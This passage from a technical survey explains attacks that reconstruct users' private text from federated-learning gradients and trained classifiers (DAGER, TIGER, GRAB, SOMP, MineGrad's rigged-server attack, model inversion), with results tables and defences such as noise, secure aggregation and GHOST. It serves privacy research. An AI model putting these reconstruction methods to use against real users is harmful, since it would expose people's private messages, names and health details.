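When a batch contains several posts, the first-layer check produces a short list of possible tokens for each position but doesn't show which tokens belong to the same post. The second layer's gradient helps to match them, because a token's vector at that layer also depends on the tokens before it. DAGER runs "Second round" through the first layer and compares the result with the subspace from the second layer's gradient. This pair passes, but "Second" followed by a word from another post should fail. DAGER then extends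 each opening that passed, one token at a time, until no extension passes. In a GPT-2 batch of 32 texts and 391 tokens, the first-layer check reduced about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second-layer check reduced those to the 32 correct ones.

Neither test depends on how likely the text is as English, so DAGER, unlike LAMP and FILM, is not biased towards common wording. A handle or a misspelling should be no harder to recover than an ordinary word.

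This procedure works for decoders, such as GPT-2 and Llama, in which a token's vector depends only on that token and those before it. In an encoder, such as BERT, every vector depends on the entire text, so DAGER has to test complete texts rather than openings. With eight texts of ten tokens each, there can be eight candidates at each position, giving $8^{10}$, or about 1.1 billion, combinations. To shorten the search, DAGER starts with the shortest texts, removes tokens it has already placed, and considers at most ten million combinations.

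### How well DAGER works

Petrov and colleagues tested the attack on models classifying sentences from three of the collections used in the earlier experiments: CoLA's short example sentences and the film reviews in SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. The table gives ROUGE-2 scores for two decoders, in per cent, averaged over 100 batches.

| Model | Hidden size | Text | 16 texts per batch | 32 texts | 64 texts | 128 texts |
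|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | CoLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 98 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | CoLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

For comparison, LAMP scored 2% on GPT-2 with only eight CoLA sentences per batch. DAGER was more than ten times as fast as LAMP on batches of eight film reviews, because it never computes a full gradient for a guess. It recovered a single 512-token legal text from GPT-2's gradients without error.

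On BERT, DAGER's scores fell as the number of combinations grew. It recovered everything with one text per batch, but with eight texts per batch its ROUGE-2 was 49% on CoLA and 11% on Rotten Tomatoes, compared with 13% and 2% for LAMP.

DAGER recovered less text from large batches when Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) tested it in *FedSpy-LLM*. On GPT-2 with 32 Rotten Tomatoes reviews, they measured a ROUGE-2 of 34%, compared with the 98% Petrov and colleagues had reported. With 64 CoLA sentences, they measured 72% instead of 100%. They attribute the lower scores to larger batches having more tokens and more repeated tokens, but that cannot explain why the two teams' results differ so much for the same model, dataset and batch size. Each team was presenting its own attack, so DAGER's true recovery rate for large batches remains uncertain. Both teams measured over 99% for single texts on BERT.

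The missing last token lowers exact-match scores more than ROUGE scores. Petrov and colleagues still measured ROUGE above 99% on GPT-2 in next-word training. Shrikanth and colleagues counted only sentences recovered in full and found that DAGER recovered none, even from small batches, partly because of that token. In Mara's case, the attacker would lose "_b" from the end of the handle but would still have "@tomek", the treatment and the hospital.

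### How many posts fit

The test can reject candidates only while $T$ is below $d$. For posts of 30 tokens, this limits a batch to 25 posts on a model with a hidden size of 768, 136 on Llama 2 7B, and 273 on Llama 3.1 70B, which has a hidden size of 8,192. Larger models therefore expose larger batches. The GPT-2 scores in the table fit this limit. In a batch of 64, texts must average fewer than 12 tokens, which is plausible for CoLA's sentences of four to nine words but not for reviews of ten to 27 words. Switching to GPT-2 Large, which has a hidden size of 1,280, raised ROUGE-2 on those 64 reviews from 1% to 38%.

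The attacker can sometimes exceed this limit slightly. Identical input vectors together add only one dimension, so repeated tokens can leave room for a few more. If the layer has biases, the attacker can also recover exactly one more token. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) divide each set of weight gradients by the matching bias gradient, which gives weighted sums of the inputs whose weights add up to 1. For three independent vectors in three dimensions, these sums fill only the plane through the three points, so the attacker could still reject candidates outside it. Bouros and Liavas tested the idea on images, and one extra token hardly matters at a hidden size of 768.

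When a batch exceeds the limit, DAGER ignores the 20 weakest directions in the gradient and tests against the rest. This raised ROUGE-1 from 0% to 30% for 128 CoLA sentences on GPT-2. The limit is specific to this test, since Shrikanth and colleagues recover sentences beyond it with other methods.

None of these experiments used social-media text, but the limit still applies to posts because it depends only on the number of tokens and the hidden size. Tokenizers split handles, links and odd spellings into more tokens than ordinary words, so a batch of posts may reach the limit with fewer words than a batch of ordinary prose.

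### From a test to a distance

At the first layer, DAGER accepts a candidate token only if it lies within 0.00001 of the subspace. If a phone adds noise to its gradient or rounds it, the subspace that the attacker computes tilts slightly, and the true tokens can fail this test. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) drops the threshold and instead minimises the distance to the subspace. Meerza and colleagues had already used such a distance as an extra penalty alongside gradient matching, which TIGER does not use.

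To recover a token from a decoder, TIGER starts with a random embedding $\bar z$, runs it through the first layers of the model together with the tokens already recovered, and adjusts it to reduce

$$\ell(\bar z) = \sum_{l=1}^{15} \operatorname{dist}\!\left(\frac{\bar z^{\,l}}{\lVert \bar z^{\,l} \rVert},\; S^{l}\right)^{2},$$

where $\bar z^{\,l}$ is the vector that enters attention layer $l$ and $S^l$ is the subspace from that layer's gradient. Dividing by the length stops the search from shrinking the vector to zero, a point that lies in every subspace. TIGER repeats the search from 500 starting points, keeps the result with the lowest total, and picks the vocabulary entry whose embedding points in the most similar direction.

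In the three-dimensional example, one layer would not be enough. A search that started at $(1,1,0)$ would end on the plane in the direction of $(1,1,2)$, halfway between the two true tokens, so its distance would be zero even though it had found neither. Later layers transform the vector nonlinearly, so a mixture that fits the first subspace is unlikely to fit the next fourteen. In the experiments, recovery improved quickly over the first few layers and levelled off at ten to fifteen.

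The search can also find the same text repeatedly. For decoders, TIGER penalises an opening token that resembles the openings it has already found. For encoders, it has to adjust all the tokens in the batch together, and it adds a second distance, which is small only if every direction in the gradient's subspace lies close to the span of the recovered vectors. Four copies of one text fail this test because their vectors leave some directions uncovered. Without the second distance, average ROUGE-1 on four-text batches fell from 72% to 41%, and in three of ten attacks all four reconstructions were versions of the same text.

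TIGER assumes the attacker knows the number of texts and the length of each. DAGER also uses the number of texts but does not need their lengths.

### Results with noise and rounding

Kalikman and colleagues tested TIGER on Wikipedia passages with two Google models, the decoder Gemma-3-4B-IT and the encoder EmbeddingGemma-300M, which turns texts into vectors. In the noise tests, they added an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of the gradient. The table gives ROUGE-1 in per cent for Gemma with 16-token passages, averaged over ten batches.

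| Texts per batch | DAGER, no noise | DAGER, any noise | TIGER, no noise | TIGER, σ = 0.00001 | TIGER, σ = 0.0001 | TIGER, σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 0 | 99 | 97 | 94 | 71 |
| 2 | 92 | 0 | 99 | 90 | 50 | 38 |
| 4 | 91 | 0 | 99 | 93 | 42 | 28 |
| 8 | 86 | 0 | 92 | 84 | 28 | 19 |

TIGER's ROUGE-1 stays above 70% at $\sigma = 0.001$ only when the gradient comes from a single short text. With two texts, the score drops to 38%.

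For DAGER's scores of zero, Kalikman and colleagues appear to have used the standard version, with its strict first threshold. Petrov and colleagues had tried a variant for noisy gradients that averages the distance over several layers. On single film reviews with GPT-2, it reached a ROUGE-1 of 74% at $\sigma = 0.00001$ and 21% at 0.0001. The two sets of scores come from different models, whose gradients may differ in size, so comparing them does not show how much TIGER improves on the variant.

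On EmbeddingGemma, TIGER's ROUGE-1 without noise was 91% for one 16-token text and 60% for a batch of sixteen such texts. LAMP scored 10% and 23% on the same batches. At $\sigma = 0.00001$, the weakest noise tested, TIGER fell to 48% for one text and 22% for sixteen, where it was no better than LAMP. Kalikman and colleagues did not run DAGER on this model. EmbeddingGemma adds positions only after computing the queries, so DAGER's first test would produce tokens without positions, and the tokens from two 16-token texts could be arranged in about $10^{35}$ ways.

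Length mainly affected how well TIGER recovered word order. For a single text of 128 tokens, its ROUGE-1 on the encoder was still 82%, but its ROUGE-L was 44%, compared with a ROUGE-L of 87% for 16 tokens. A post the length of Mara's is therefore an easy target by this measure too. TIGER draws its starting points from the typical embeddings of Wikipedia text, which could be a disadvantage with slang. Using film reviews instead made almost no difference, though neither source resembles a typical post.

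Rounding the gradients hindered recovery less than adding noise did. When Kalikman and colleagues stored the gradients in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, TIGER's ROUGE-1 fell from 99% to 95% on Gemma and from 72% to 66% on EmbeddingGemma. DAGER's fell to zero on Gemma, but Petrov and colleagues had reported over 99% for DAGER with Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits. The experiments used different models and perhaps different 16-bit formats, so rounding gradients to 16 bits is not a dependable defence against either attack.

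### What privacy budget the noise provides

Kalikman and colleagues describe the noisy setting as defended by differential privacy, but they report no epsilon. They also do not clip the gradients before adding noise, so the noise alone does not guarantee a finite privacy budget.

A hypothetical calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose the phone did clip its gradient to a length $C$ before adding the noise. For a single gradient, a standard bound on the budget is

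$$\varepsilon \le \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{C^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With $C = 1$, $\sigma = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, this gives an epsilon of about 505,000, which is no protection. If the noise were as large as the clipping length, epsilon would be about 5. To reach that figure with $\sigma = 0.001$, the phone would have to clip its gradient to a length of 0.001. TIGER therefore works despite a small amount of noise that stops the standard version of DAGER, but nobody has shown that it works against a meaningful differential privacy guarantee.

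A developer may be able to add more noise than the attack tests used without losing much accuracy. When Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on questions about invented facts, its accuracy hardly changed until $\sigma$ exceeded 0.01, ten times the strongest noise they tested TIGER against. But the effect on accuracy depends on the model and the task. In Petrov and colleagues' experiments with sentiment classifiers, noise of 0.001 or more cut accuracy from over 87% to below 80%.

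## Gradient leakage under realistic federated training

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker had the exact gradient that one phone computed in a single step on the full model. Deployed federated training differs on nearly all of these points. For their survey, Du and colleagues tested attacks under more realistic conditions, mostly on images, and concluded that gradient inversion is fragile and easy to defend against. Attacks designed for text have since overcome some of the obstacles they identified, but recovering individual posts from a gradient summed over thousands of them remains very hard.

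### Dropout, frozen layers and unknown lengths

Many developers train with dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers passing between layers, often 10%, to zero at every step so that the model doesn't depend on a few of them. The same post then produces a different gradient each time, so an attacker who computes the gradient of the correct text without dropout won't get a match. If developers freeze the embedding table, the attacker also can't use its gradient to find which words a post contains. LAMP's tests assumed that the attacker knows the label and length of each text, which a real attacker doesn't.

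Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, designed GRAB for these conditions. Because dropout is another unknown, GRAB adjusts a dummy dropout mask along with the dummy text and labels. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each value that dropout could have removed. After 2,000 adjustment steps, GRAB converts the dummy embeddings to tokens and reorders them. To do this, it tries each recovered token at each position in turn and keeps the four versions whose gradients match best. The tokens include the padding that fills up shorter texts in a batch, so the search can also find where a text ends. GRAB repeats this cycle up to five times. Unlike LAMP, it orders words by gradient distance alone, so it has no built-in preference for standard English.

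In attacks on BERT using single CoLA sentences, with dropout on and the embeddings frozen, GRAB reached a ROUGE-1 of 88% and a ROUGE-2 of 64%, compared with 76% and 36% for the better variant of LAMP. The 92.9% recovery rate in GRAB's abstract comes from an easier setting, without dropout and with trainable embeddings. Increasing dropout is not a workable defence, because at a rate of 40% the classifier did no better than guessing, while GRAB still recovered a large part of the text.

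Feng and colleagues also tested GRAB on text written by ordinary users of the question site Yahoo Answers. The table gives scores in per cent for attacks in which the attacker did not know the labels.

| Text | Measure | 1 text per batch | 2 texts | 4 texts | 8 texts | 16 texts | 32 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | ROUGE-1 | 89 | 79 | 68 | 66 | 62 | 54 |
| CoLA | ROUGE-2 | 66 | 52 | 37 | 34 | 32 | 23 |
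| Yahoo Answers | ROUGE-1 | 85 | 74 | 63 | 56 | 53 | 51 |
| Yahoo Answers | ROUGE-2 | 54 | 42 | 31 | 24 | 20 | 19 |

The scores for large batches are probably too favourable. Feng and colleagues compared each original with every recovered text in the batch and counted the best match, so the same recovered text could be counted as the match for several originals.

GRAB was also tested against pruning, in which the phone sends only the largest entries of its gradient and sets the rest to zero. Removing 99% of the entries reduced the classifier's correlation with the right answers from 0.77 to 0.45. GRAB's ROUGE-1 was still 86%, because the attacker can see which entries are zero and set the same ones to zero in the gradient of each guess.

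### Several local steps

With $g_k$ as the gradient of the batch at step $k$, the change that a phone sends after $K$ steps of federated averaging is

$$\theta_0 - \theta_K = \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(\theta_{k-1}) \approx \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(\theta_0).$$

The approximation holds while the parameters barely move, which is common in fine-tuning because developers use small learning rates. Dividing the parameter change by $\eta$ then gives an attacker roughly the gradient of all the phone's batches at the starting parameters, which the server knows. An attack designed for one step can therefore treat the small batches as a single large one.

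In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) measured how much text this approximation loses, using GPT-2 and film reviews. At a learning rate of 0.0001, their attack's ROUGE-2 was 98% after two passes over the phone's data and 94% after twenty. With ten passes and a learning rate of 0.00001, it was 99%. Splitting the data into smaller batches, which means more steps per pass, lowered the score to 91%. These results are consistent with the approximation's error growing as the parameters move further. Li and Li do not report how many reviews the phone held, so the result is weak evidence about phones with hundreds of messages. Shrikanth and colleagues found no change in their attack's recovery across 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps. Local steps alone are therefore weak protection at the learning rates typical of fine-tuning.

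### Finding the texts that explain a total

Combining many posts in one gradient is a greater obstacle. It makes no difference to the attacker whether 32 posts come from one phone or from eight phones with four posts each, because the average gradient is the same. SOMP, the attack by Li and Li, separates the texts in one phone's batch, but its method would apply equally to a total over several phones. It has three stages:

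1. Rank the vocabulary. An attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own slice of the query table. SOMP measures how far each token lies from the subspace of each head's gradient, combines this with two other clues, and keeps between about 1,000 and 3,200 tokens.
2. Build candidate sentences from these tokens with a beam search, which favours sentences that fit the second layer's gradient and read fluently.
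3. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of every candidate and look for a small set $S$ of candidates, with weights $\alpha_i$, whose sum comes closest to the observed total:

$$g_{\text{mix}} \approx \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i\, g_i .$$

Trying every possible set would take too long, so SOMP uses a greedy method called orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the candidate whose gradient is closest in direction to the total, subtracts that candidate's share, and compares the other candidates with the remainder. It recalculates all the weights after each pick.

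Suppose the total is $(3, 1, 2)$ and there are three candidates with gradients $a = (3,0,1)$, $b = (0,1,1)$ and $c = (1,1,0)$, of which $a$ and $b$ belong to the true texts. SOMP scores each candidate by taking the dot product of its gradient with the total and dividing by the gradient's length. This gives 3.48 for $a$, 2.12 for $b$ and 2.83 for $c$, so the false candidate scores higher than $b$. SOMP picks $a$ with a weight of 1.1, and subtracting $1.1a$ from the total leaves $(-0.3, 1, 0.9)$. Against this remainder, $b$ scores 1.34 and $c$ only 0.49. With a weight of 1 each, $a$ and $b$ add up exactly to the total.

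Li and Li compared SOMP with DAGER on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and a hidden size of 4,096. On batches of eight IMDB film reviews, each up to 512 tokens long, SOMP had a ROUGE-1 score of 88% and DAGER 69%. On a stricter measure, which Li and Li label ROUGE-L in one table and ROUGE-2 in another, SOMP scored 74% and DAGER 39%. On the short sentences of CoLA, the ROUGE-1 scores were closer, at 99% for SOMP and 95% for DAGER. SOMP is therefore useful mainly for long texts, because DAGER already recovers small batches of short ones well.

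Shrikanth and colleagues got a very different result when they ran SOMP on gradient totals over several clients. It recovered no sentence exactly, even when the total covered fewer tokens than the hidden size. They could not obtain the original program, so they wrote their own version. They also attacked next-word training, in which the last token of a text drops out of the attention gradient, whereas Li and Li attacked classifiers. These differences may explain the conflict, but so far only one team's experiments have produced high scores for SOMP.

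### An attacker among the users

A participant in federated training has less information than the server, since she sees only the model before and after each round. Shrikanth and colleagues showed in November 2026 that this can be enough to reconstruct other people's sentences. With $c$ participants of equal weight, the average gradient is $G = (\theta_t - \theta_{t+1})/\eta$. The attacker knows her own gradient, $G_{\text{adv}}$, and removes it:

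$$R_0 = \frac{cG - G_{\text{adv}}}{c-1} .$$

The result is the average gradient of everyone else. Her program first extracts a list of tokens from the embedding rows, as described earlier, and then has to find out which token followed which. For this it uses the model's output table, whose gradient has one row $o_v$ for each token $v$:

$$-o_v = \sum_{x\,:\,v \text{ follows } x} \alpha_x h_x \;-\; \sum_{\text{all } x} \alpha_x\, p_\theta(v \mid x)\, h_x .$$

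Here $x$ is an opening of some training sentence, $h_x$ is the model's internal vector after processing it, and $\alpha_x$ is a positive weight. The left-hand sum contains the vectors of exactly the openings that $v$ followed. If Mara's post is in the total, the vector for "Second round of" is part of the row for "chemo". The other sum is a background that all rows share, and the attack filters most of it out. A beam search then extends each opening with the tokens whose rows fit best, with a slight preference for fluent text.

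Most of the resulting sentences are wrong, so the attack checks each one. It computes the gradient the candidate would have produced and compares it with $R_0$ separately for each token. If the sentence was in the training data, the two should agree up to a scale factor $\beta$. A word that occurs in only one sentence can match almost perfectly, but a common word like "on" usually fails because its row mixes contributions from many sentences. The attack accepts a candidate if at least three of its tokens match with nearly the same $\beta$ and one of them is near the end of the sentence.

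It then subtracts the gradients of all the sentences accepted so far, $\hat X$, and searches again:

$$R = R_0 - \sum_{(x,\,\beta_x) \in \hat X} \beta_x\, \nabla_\theta L(x) .$$

If "chemo" occurs in two sentences, then once the attack has found and subtracted one of them, the row for "chemo" contains only the other, which makes it easier to find and check. The loop ends when a pass finds nothing new.

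The main experiments used Pythia-160M, an open model with a hidden size of 768. In one, four clients each contributed 32 film-review sentences, cut to at most 16 tokens, for a total of 2,048 tokens. The attack recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly on the first pass and 100 after seven more, with no false ones. With Enron emails, it recovered 123 of 128 sentences, including names and phone numbers. The abstract reports that the attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences for totals of up to four times the hidden size, and that every accepted sentence was correct. It does not specify the model or dataset. The Enron result is higher, at 96% for a total of 2.7 times the hidden size, so the 80.2% may apply only to totals near the upper end of that range. Recovery fell to 41–43% for 512 sentences of eight tokens and approached zero for the largest totals.

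The perfect precision doesn't hold everywhere either. With emails of up to 96 tokens, a third of the accepted texts were wrong. The attack also depends on several conditions:

- The clients have to train all the model's parameters. The derivation assumes a single step without dropout, though recovery survived several local steps in the tests.
- The full attack works only on models whose blocks run attention and the feed-forward layer side by side, such as Pythia and GPT-J. In GPT-2, Llama and most other models, the feed-forward layer comes after attention. A reduced version recovered only four to six of 32 sentences from GPT-2, and across all the GPT-2 tests a third of the accepted sentences were wrong.
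- The server has to apply a plain average. When it used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient by its own size, the attack recovered nothing.
- The gradients have to be free of noise. Every level of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tried reduced exact recovery to zero, whereas clipping had no effect.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing any single phone's gradient. In the protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its gradient and the other subtracts. Suppose phones A, B and C hold the values 3, 5 and 1. A and B agree on 40, A and C on 7, and B and C on 12. A sends 3 + 40 + 7 = 50, B sends 5 − 40 + 12 = −23, and C sends 1 − 7 − 12 = −18. The server adds these and gets 9, the true total, but can't tell what any phone contributed.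 Real phones do this for every entry of the gradient and use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so each masked value looks random.

The protocol makes DAGER and TIGER much harder to carry out, because their limit on the number of tokens now applies to all phones together. If 100 phones each contribute ten posts of 15 tokens, the summed gradient covers 15,000 tokens, almost twenty times the hidden size of GPT-2. But the server still receives that sum, which gives it about as much information as the participant had in the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, since that participant never saw an individual gradient either. The protocol also doesn't protect Mara if the operator controls all the other phones in her round and can subtract their gradients.

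### Small adapters and a malicious server

Phones rarely have enough memory to fine-tune a whole model. A popular alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a $D \times D$ weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction $BA$, the product of a $D \times r$ matrix $B$ and an $r \times D$ matrix $A$. The rank $r$ is usually between 1 and 64. With $D = 768$ and $r = 4$, the phone trains 6,144 numbers per weight matrix instead of 589,824, and sends only their gradients.

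Training only the low-rank matrices helps a good deal against an honest server. Their gradients span at most $r$ dimensions, so DAGER's test works only if the batch has no more than $r$ tokens. At a rank of 4, even Mara's post would be too long for the test to work.

A malicious server can get around the limit by rigging the model it sends out. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, describe how to do this for text classifiers. The server gives every position in the text its own pair of places in the token vectors and writes 100 into one and −100 into the other. It sets the attention and feed-forward layers so that these vectors pass through unchanged. It also sets up the adapter so that each column of $B$ responds to one target position $t$. If $y^{(i)}$ is the vector of the $i$-th token and $a$ and $b$ are the two places belonging to $t$, the gradient of column $n$ is approximately

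$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B_{:,n}} \approx \kappa \sum_i \left(-\,y^{(i)}_a\, y^{(i)}_b\right) y^{(i)} \approx 10{,}000\,\kappa\; y^{(t)},$$

where $\kappa$ is a number that the server can calculate. Only the target token has large values in both places, so its vector drowns out all the others. The server divides by the known factor, subtracts the position's contribution, and looks up the nearest entry in the embedding table. One layer reveals $r$ tokens, and the server can assign other positions to other layers. With a rank of 4, four layers reveal 16 tokens.

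Sami and colleagues tested the attack on 100 texts of 16 tokens from each of several collections, including questions from Yahoo Answers and customer reviews from Yelp. On RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT, ROUGE-L was 100% for both. On BERT-large, it was 94% for Yahoo Answers and 91% for Yelp. The attack also recovered text with unusual spelling, including one that began "iv been doing alot more excersise" and went on to give the writer's daily calories. It was less effective on longer texts, recovering 79% of tokens from Yahoo texts of 32 tokens, although a server that also rigs the embedding table can do better.

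When several texts share a batch, the server obtains an average of the vectors at each position and lists the tokens that resemble it most. This identified over 99% of tokens with eight texts per batch, but with 64 texts it identified 46% on Yahoo Answers and 44% on Yelp. The server learns which words occurred at each position, but not which of them belong to the same post.

Secure aggregation doesn't stop a server of this kind, because the server can send the rigged adapter to Mara and all-zero adapters to everyone else. The other phones then return gradients of zero, so the total is Mara's gradient. In tests with up to 100 users, Sami and colleagues used the total to recover all tokens in 16-token texts and 80% of those in 32-token texts.

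Ordinary training settings can still interfere with the attack. Dropout of 10% reduced recovery on Yahoo Answers to 94% of tokens, and dropout of 40% reduced it to 59%. Clipping the gradients to a length of 1 defeated the attack. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 did not, but the rigged model produces unusually large gradients, so this result is weak evidence of how much noise would protect ordinary ones.

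### Detecting a malicious server

MineGrad's rigged model predicts the same class for every text, so a phone that tested it on a few examples with known answers would detect the problem. Sami and colleagues reply that phones usually train in the background, often at night, and that the server needs only one round. But a phone could run the check before it trains. If the model is public, the phone could also compare it with the original publisher's copy. To catch a server that singles out one user, phones could compare fingerprints of the parameters they received.

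Researchers disagree about how much such checks would achieve. Guo and colleagues judged that attacks relying on rigged models are easy to detect and therefore impractical. In 2024, Garov and colleagues showed that checks on the user's device could expose all the earlier malicious-server attacks they examined, but they then built an attack on images designed to pass such checks. Sami and colleagues also point to Shanglun Feng and Florian Tramèr's attack on full fine-tuning, which preserves the model's performance. A check on known examples can therefore catch a crude attack like MineGrad, but a server that passes isn't necessarily honest.

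### Replacing the words before training

In February 2026, Feng and colleagues, who also developed GRAB, proposed a defence called GHOST that changes the text instead of the gradient. Before training, the phone replaces every token with a "shadow" token chosen to have a different meaning but a similar embedding. Even an attacker who inverts the gradient perfectly then recovers the wrong words.

To find shadow tokens, GHOST takes each token's nearest neighbours in the embedding table and discards those likely to be related in meaning. It discards a neighbour if the two tokens share too many neighbours, if each is among the other's nearest, or if both are forms of the same word, such as "go" and "went". For each text, it then searches for the combination of shadow tokens that changes the model's internal vectors least, so that training on the altered text has nearly the same effect as training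 on the original.

The strongest attacks recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens, and Feng and colleagues report that the defence also held against attackers who knew exactly how it worked. Models trained on the altered text performed about as well as models trained on the original. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect, and the best text generator had a perplexity of 5.45, which corresponds to an average loss of 1.7 per token. These are the best results, and the average drop in accuracy may be larger. The phone must also do extra computation before training, running the model on many possible replacements for each text. The evidence of protection comes from tests against particular attacks, and the defence has no differential privacy budget.

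### What short posts would change

None of the tests of GRAB, SOMP, MineGrad or the subtract-and-repeat attack used tweets or Reddit posts. In their work on GRAB, Feng and colleagues mention a collection of tweets only to show that its texts, at 5 to 25 words, are about as long as their test sentences. The Yahoo, Yelp and IMDB texts resemble posts more than edited prose does, but they contain few handles or replies.

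Attackers have a better chance of recovering short posts. MineGrad recovered 16-token texts far more completely than 32-token ones. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 123 of 128 Enron texts of at most 16 tokens, about the length of Mara's post. Rare strings probably help their attack too, because a name or part of a handle that occurs in only one post is clear evidence of that post. Their attack would miss a reply such as "same here" because the reply has fewer than three tokens to check.

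A large number of posts in a round can cancel this advantage. Four times GPT-2's hidden size is 3,072. That many tokens is about 200 posts of 15 tokens, or two posts from each of 100 phones. If each phone trained on 50 posts instead, the round would cover 75,000 tokens, more than in any of the tests by Shrikanth and colleagues. An honest server or a fellow user would then have little chance of recovering Mara's post, but a malicious server could still isolate her phone.

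## Model inversion: rebuilding posts from classifiers and stored vectors

Gradient attacks need someone who can observe training while it happens. Model inversion usually starts later, from a finished classifier or from vectors that a service has stored. Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart gave the best-known early demonstration in 2015, using a face recognition model that output a probability for each person it knew. Their program adjusted an image until the model was as confident as possible that it showed a chosen person. For a class $y$, the attack looks for

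$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x}\; p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The resulting image was blurred, but people could often use it to pick the right person from a line-up. This worked because every training image in the class showed the same person, whereas most classes contain many people. As Song and Raghunathan (2020) point out in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, inverting a gender classifier tends to produce something like an average woman's face, which may not match any photograph in the training data.

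The same ambiguity affects text. An attack on a classifier for abusive posts may produce a typical abusive post that nobody wrote or a post from the training data. Only the second exposes a person. To tell them apart, researchers can run the same text generator without the classifier and see how much it recovers using only general knowledge of the subject.

### Steering a text generator with a classifier

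Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar (2022), in *Text Revealer*, included this comparison when they attacked classifiers based on BERT. Their attacker has the classifier's weights and knows what kind of text it was trained on, but has none of the private texts. The attack has five steps:

1. Collect public texts from the same domain and keep their most frequent phrases as openings.
2. Fine-tune GPT-2 on the public texts so that it writes in their style.
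3. Choose a label, such as "sadness", and let GPT-2 continue one of the openings.
4. Run the result through the classifier and compute the loss for that label.
5. Adjust GPT-2's internal values, but not its parameters, to lower the loss, and continue writing.

The attack assumes that a low loss means the text resembles the training data, which is only partly true. After fine-tuning on the private part of one collection, BERT correctly labelled 99.7% of the private texts, but also 91.3% of the other texts. Most texts with a low loss could therefore come from outside the training data.

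Elvis Saravia and colleagues published that collection, Emotion, in 2018. It consists of English tweets sorted into six emotions. Zhang and colleagues split it at random, treating 80% as public and 20% as private, so the attacker's public texts came from the same source as the private ones. These conditions are about as favourable to an attacker as they can be. The table gives the percentage of private tokens that each method recovered, excluding punctuation and common words such as "the". TinyBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

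| Method | Consults the classifier | TinyBERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text Revealer | Yes | 67.4 | 67.8 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 with the same openings | No | 61.2 | 59.4 |
| Direct search for a low loss, without GPT-2 | Yes | 27.5 | 34.3 |

GPT-2 recovered about 90% as many tokens without the classifier as with it, so most of the recovery reflects what GPT-2 had learned about how people tweet about their feelings. Using the classifier added 6 percentage points for TinyBERT and 8 for BERT. Chance could account for part of that gain, because the two GPT-2 runs without a classifier differ by nearly 2 points.

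The additional tokens need not have come from memorised tweets either. A classifier that has learned which words signal sadness will steer GPT-2 towards those words, many of which also occur in private tweets about sadness. Zhang and colleagues also found that the share of generated texts that a separate classifier assigned to the intended emotion rose from about 74% to 85%. This shows that steering produced more typical texts, but not that it reproduced anyone's tweet.

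The results for Yelp reviews show that the recovery rate is a poor measure of how well whole texts are reconstructed. A direct-search attack on BERT produced largely meaningless strings of tokens that still contained 75.6% of the private tokens, while fluent reviews generated by GPT-2 alone contained 73.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also printed several outputs beside real private texts. One private tweet was "i don t feel so exhausted all the time". The attack produced "feel a little exhausted feel a little bit from all the time", which shares several words but has the opposite meaning. Another private tweet, "i feel blessed amazed and yes very excited", was paired with the output "i feel blessed and grateful for the amazing new life". Many people could have written either. A Yelp example includes a restaurant's name, The Parlor, and its city, but other reviews of the restaurant may have been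 in the public part of the data.

The pairing also makes the attack look more successful than it was. For each output, Zhang and colleagues chose the private text with the longest matching series of words. Any ordinary sentence about feelings would share a series of words with some tweet in a large enough collection. The examples therefore show that the attack can imitate the private collection, but they are not evidence that it recovered particular posts.

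### Filling in the end of a planted post

A planted canary of random words makes it much easier to tell memorisation from domain knowledge, because nobody could guess the words from knowing the domain. In *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022) fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 Reddit posts to predict which of 100 subreddits each came from. They planted a canary of ten random words and tried to recover its ending. Their attacker knows the canary's opening and subreddit, and can see the probability the classifier gives that subreddit.

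To find a missing word, the attacker tries every word in the vocabulary and ranks them by

$$p_\theta(y \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},v) - \lambda\, C(v),$$

where $y$ is the subreddit, $v$ the candidate word and $C(v)$ its relative frequency in the training data. The second term penalises common words, which the classifier might otherwise favour. Applied to Mara's post, the attacker would enter "Second round of chemo at St Anne's on" with each possible next word and see which made the classifier most confident of a cancer support subreddit.

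This failed at first because the classifier was confident of the subreddit from the opening alone, so every ending scored about the same. Elmahdy and colleagues therefore planted a supporting canary in each of the other 99 subreddits, with the same opening but a different ending. The classifier then had to learn the ending to tell the subreddits apart.

The table gives the share of ten runs in which the correct last word was among the attacker's top candidates. The original canary was always in the rarest subreddit.

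| Copies of the canary | Among top 50 | Among top 100 | Among top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 25 | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| 10 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Random guessing | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

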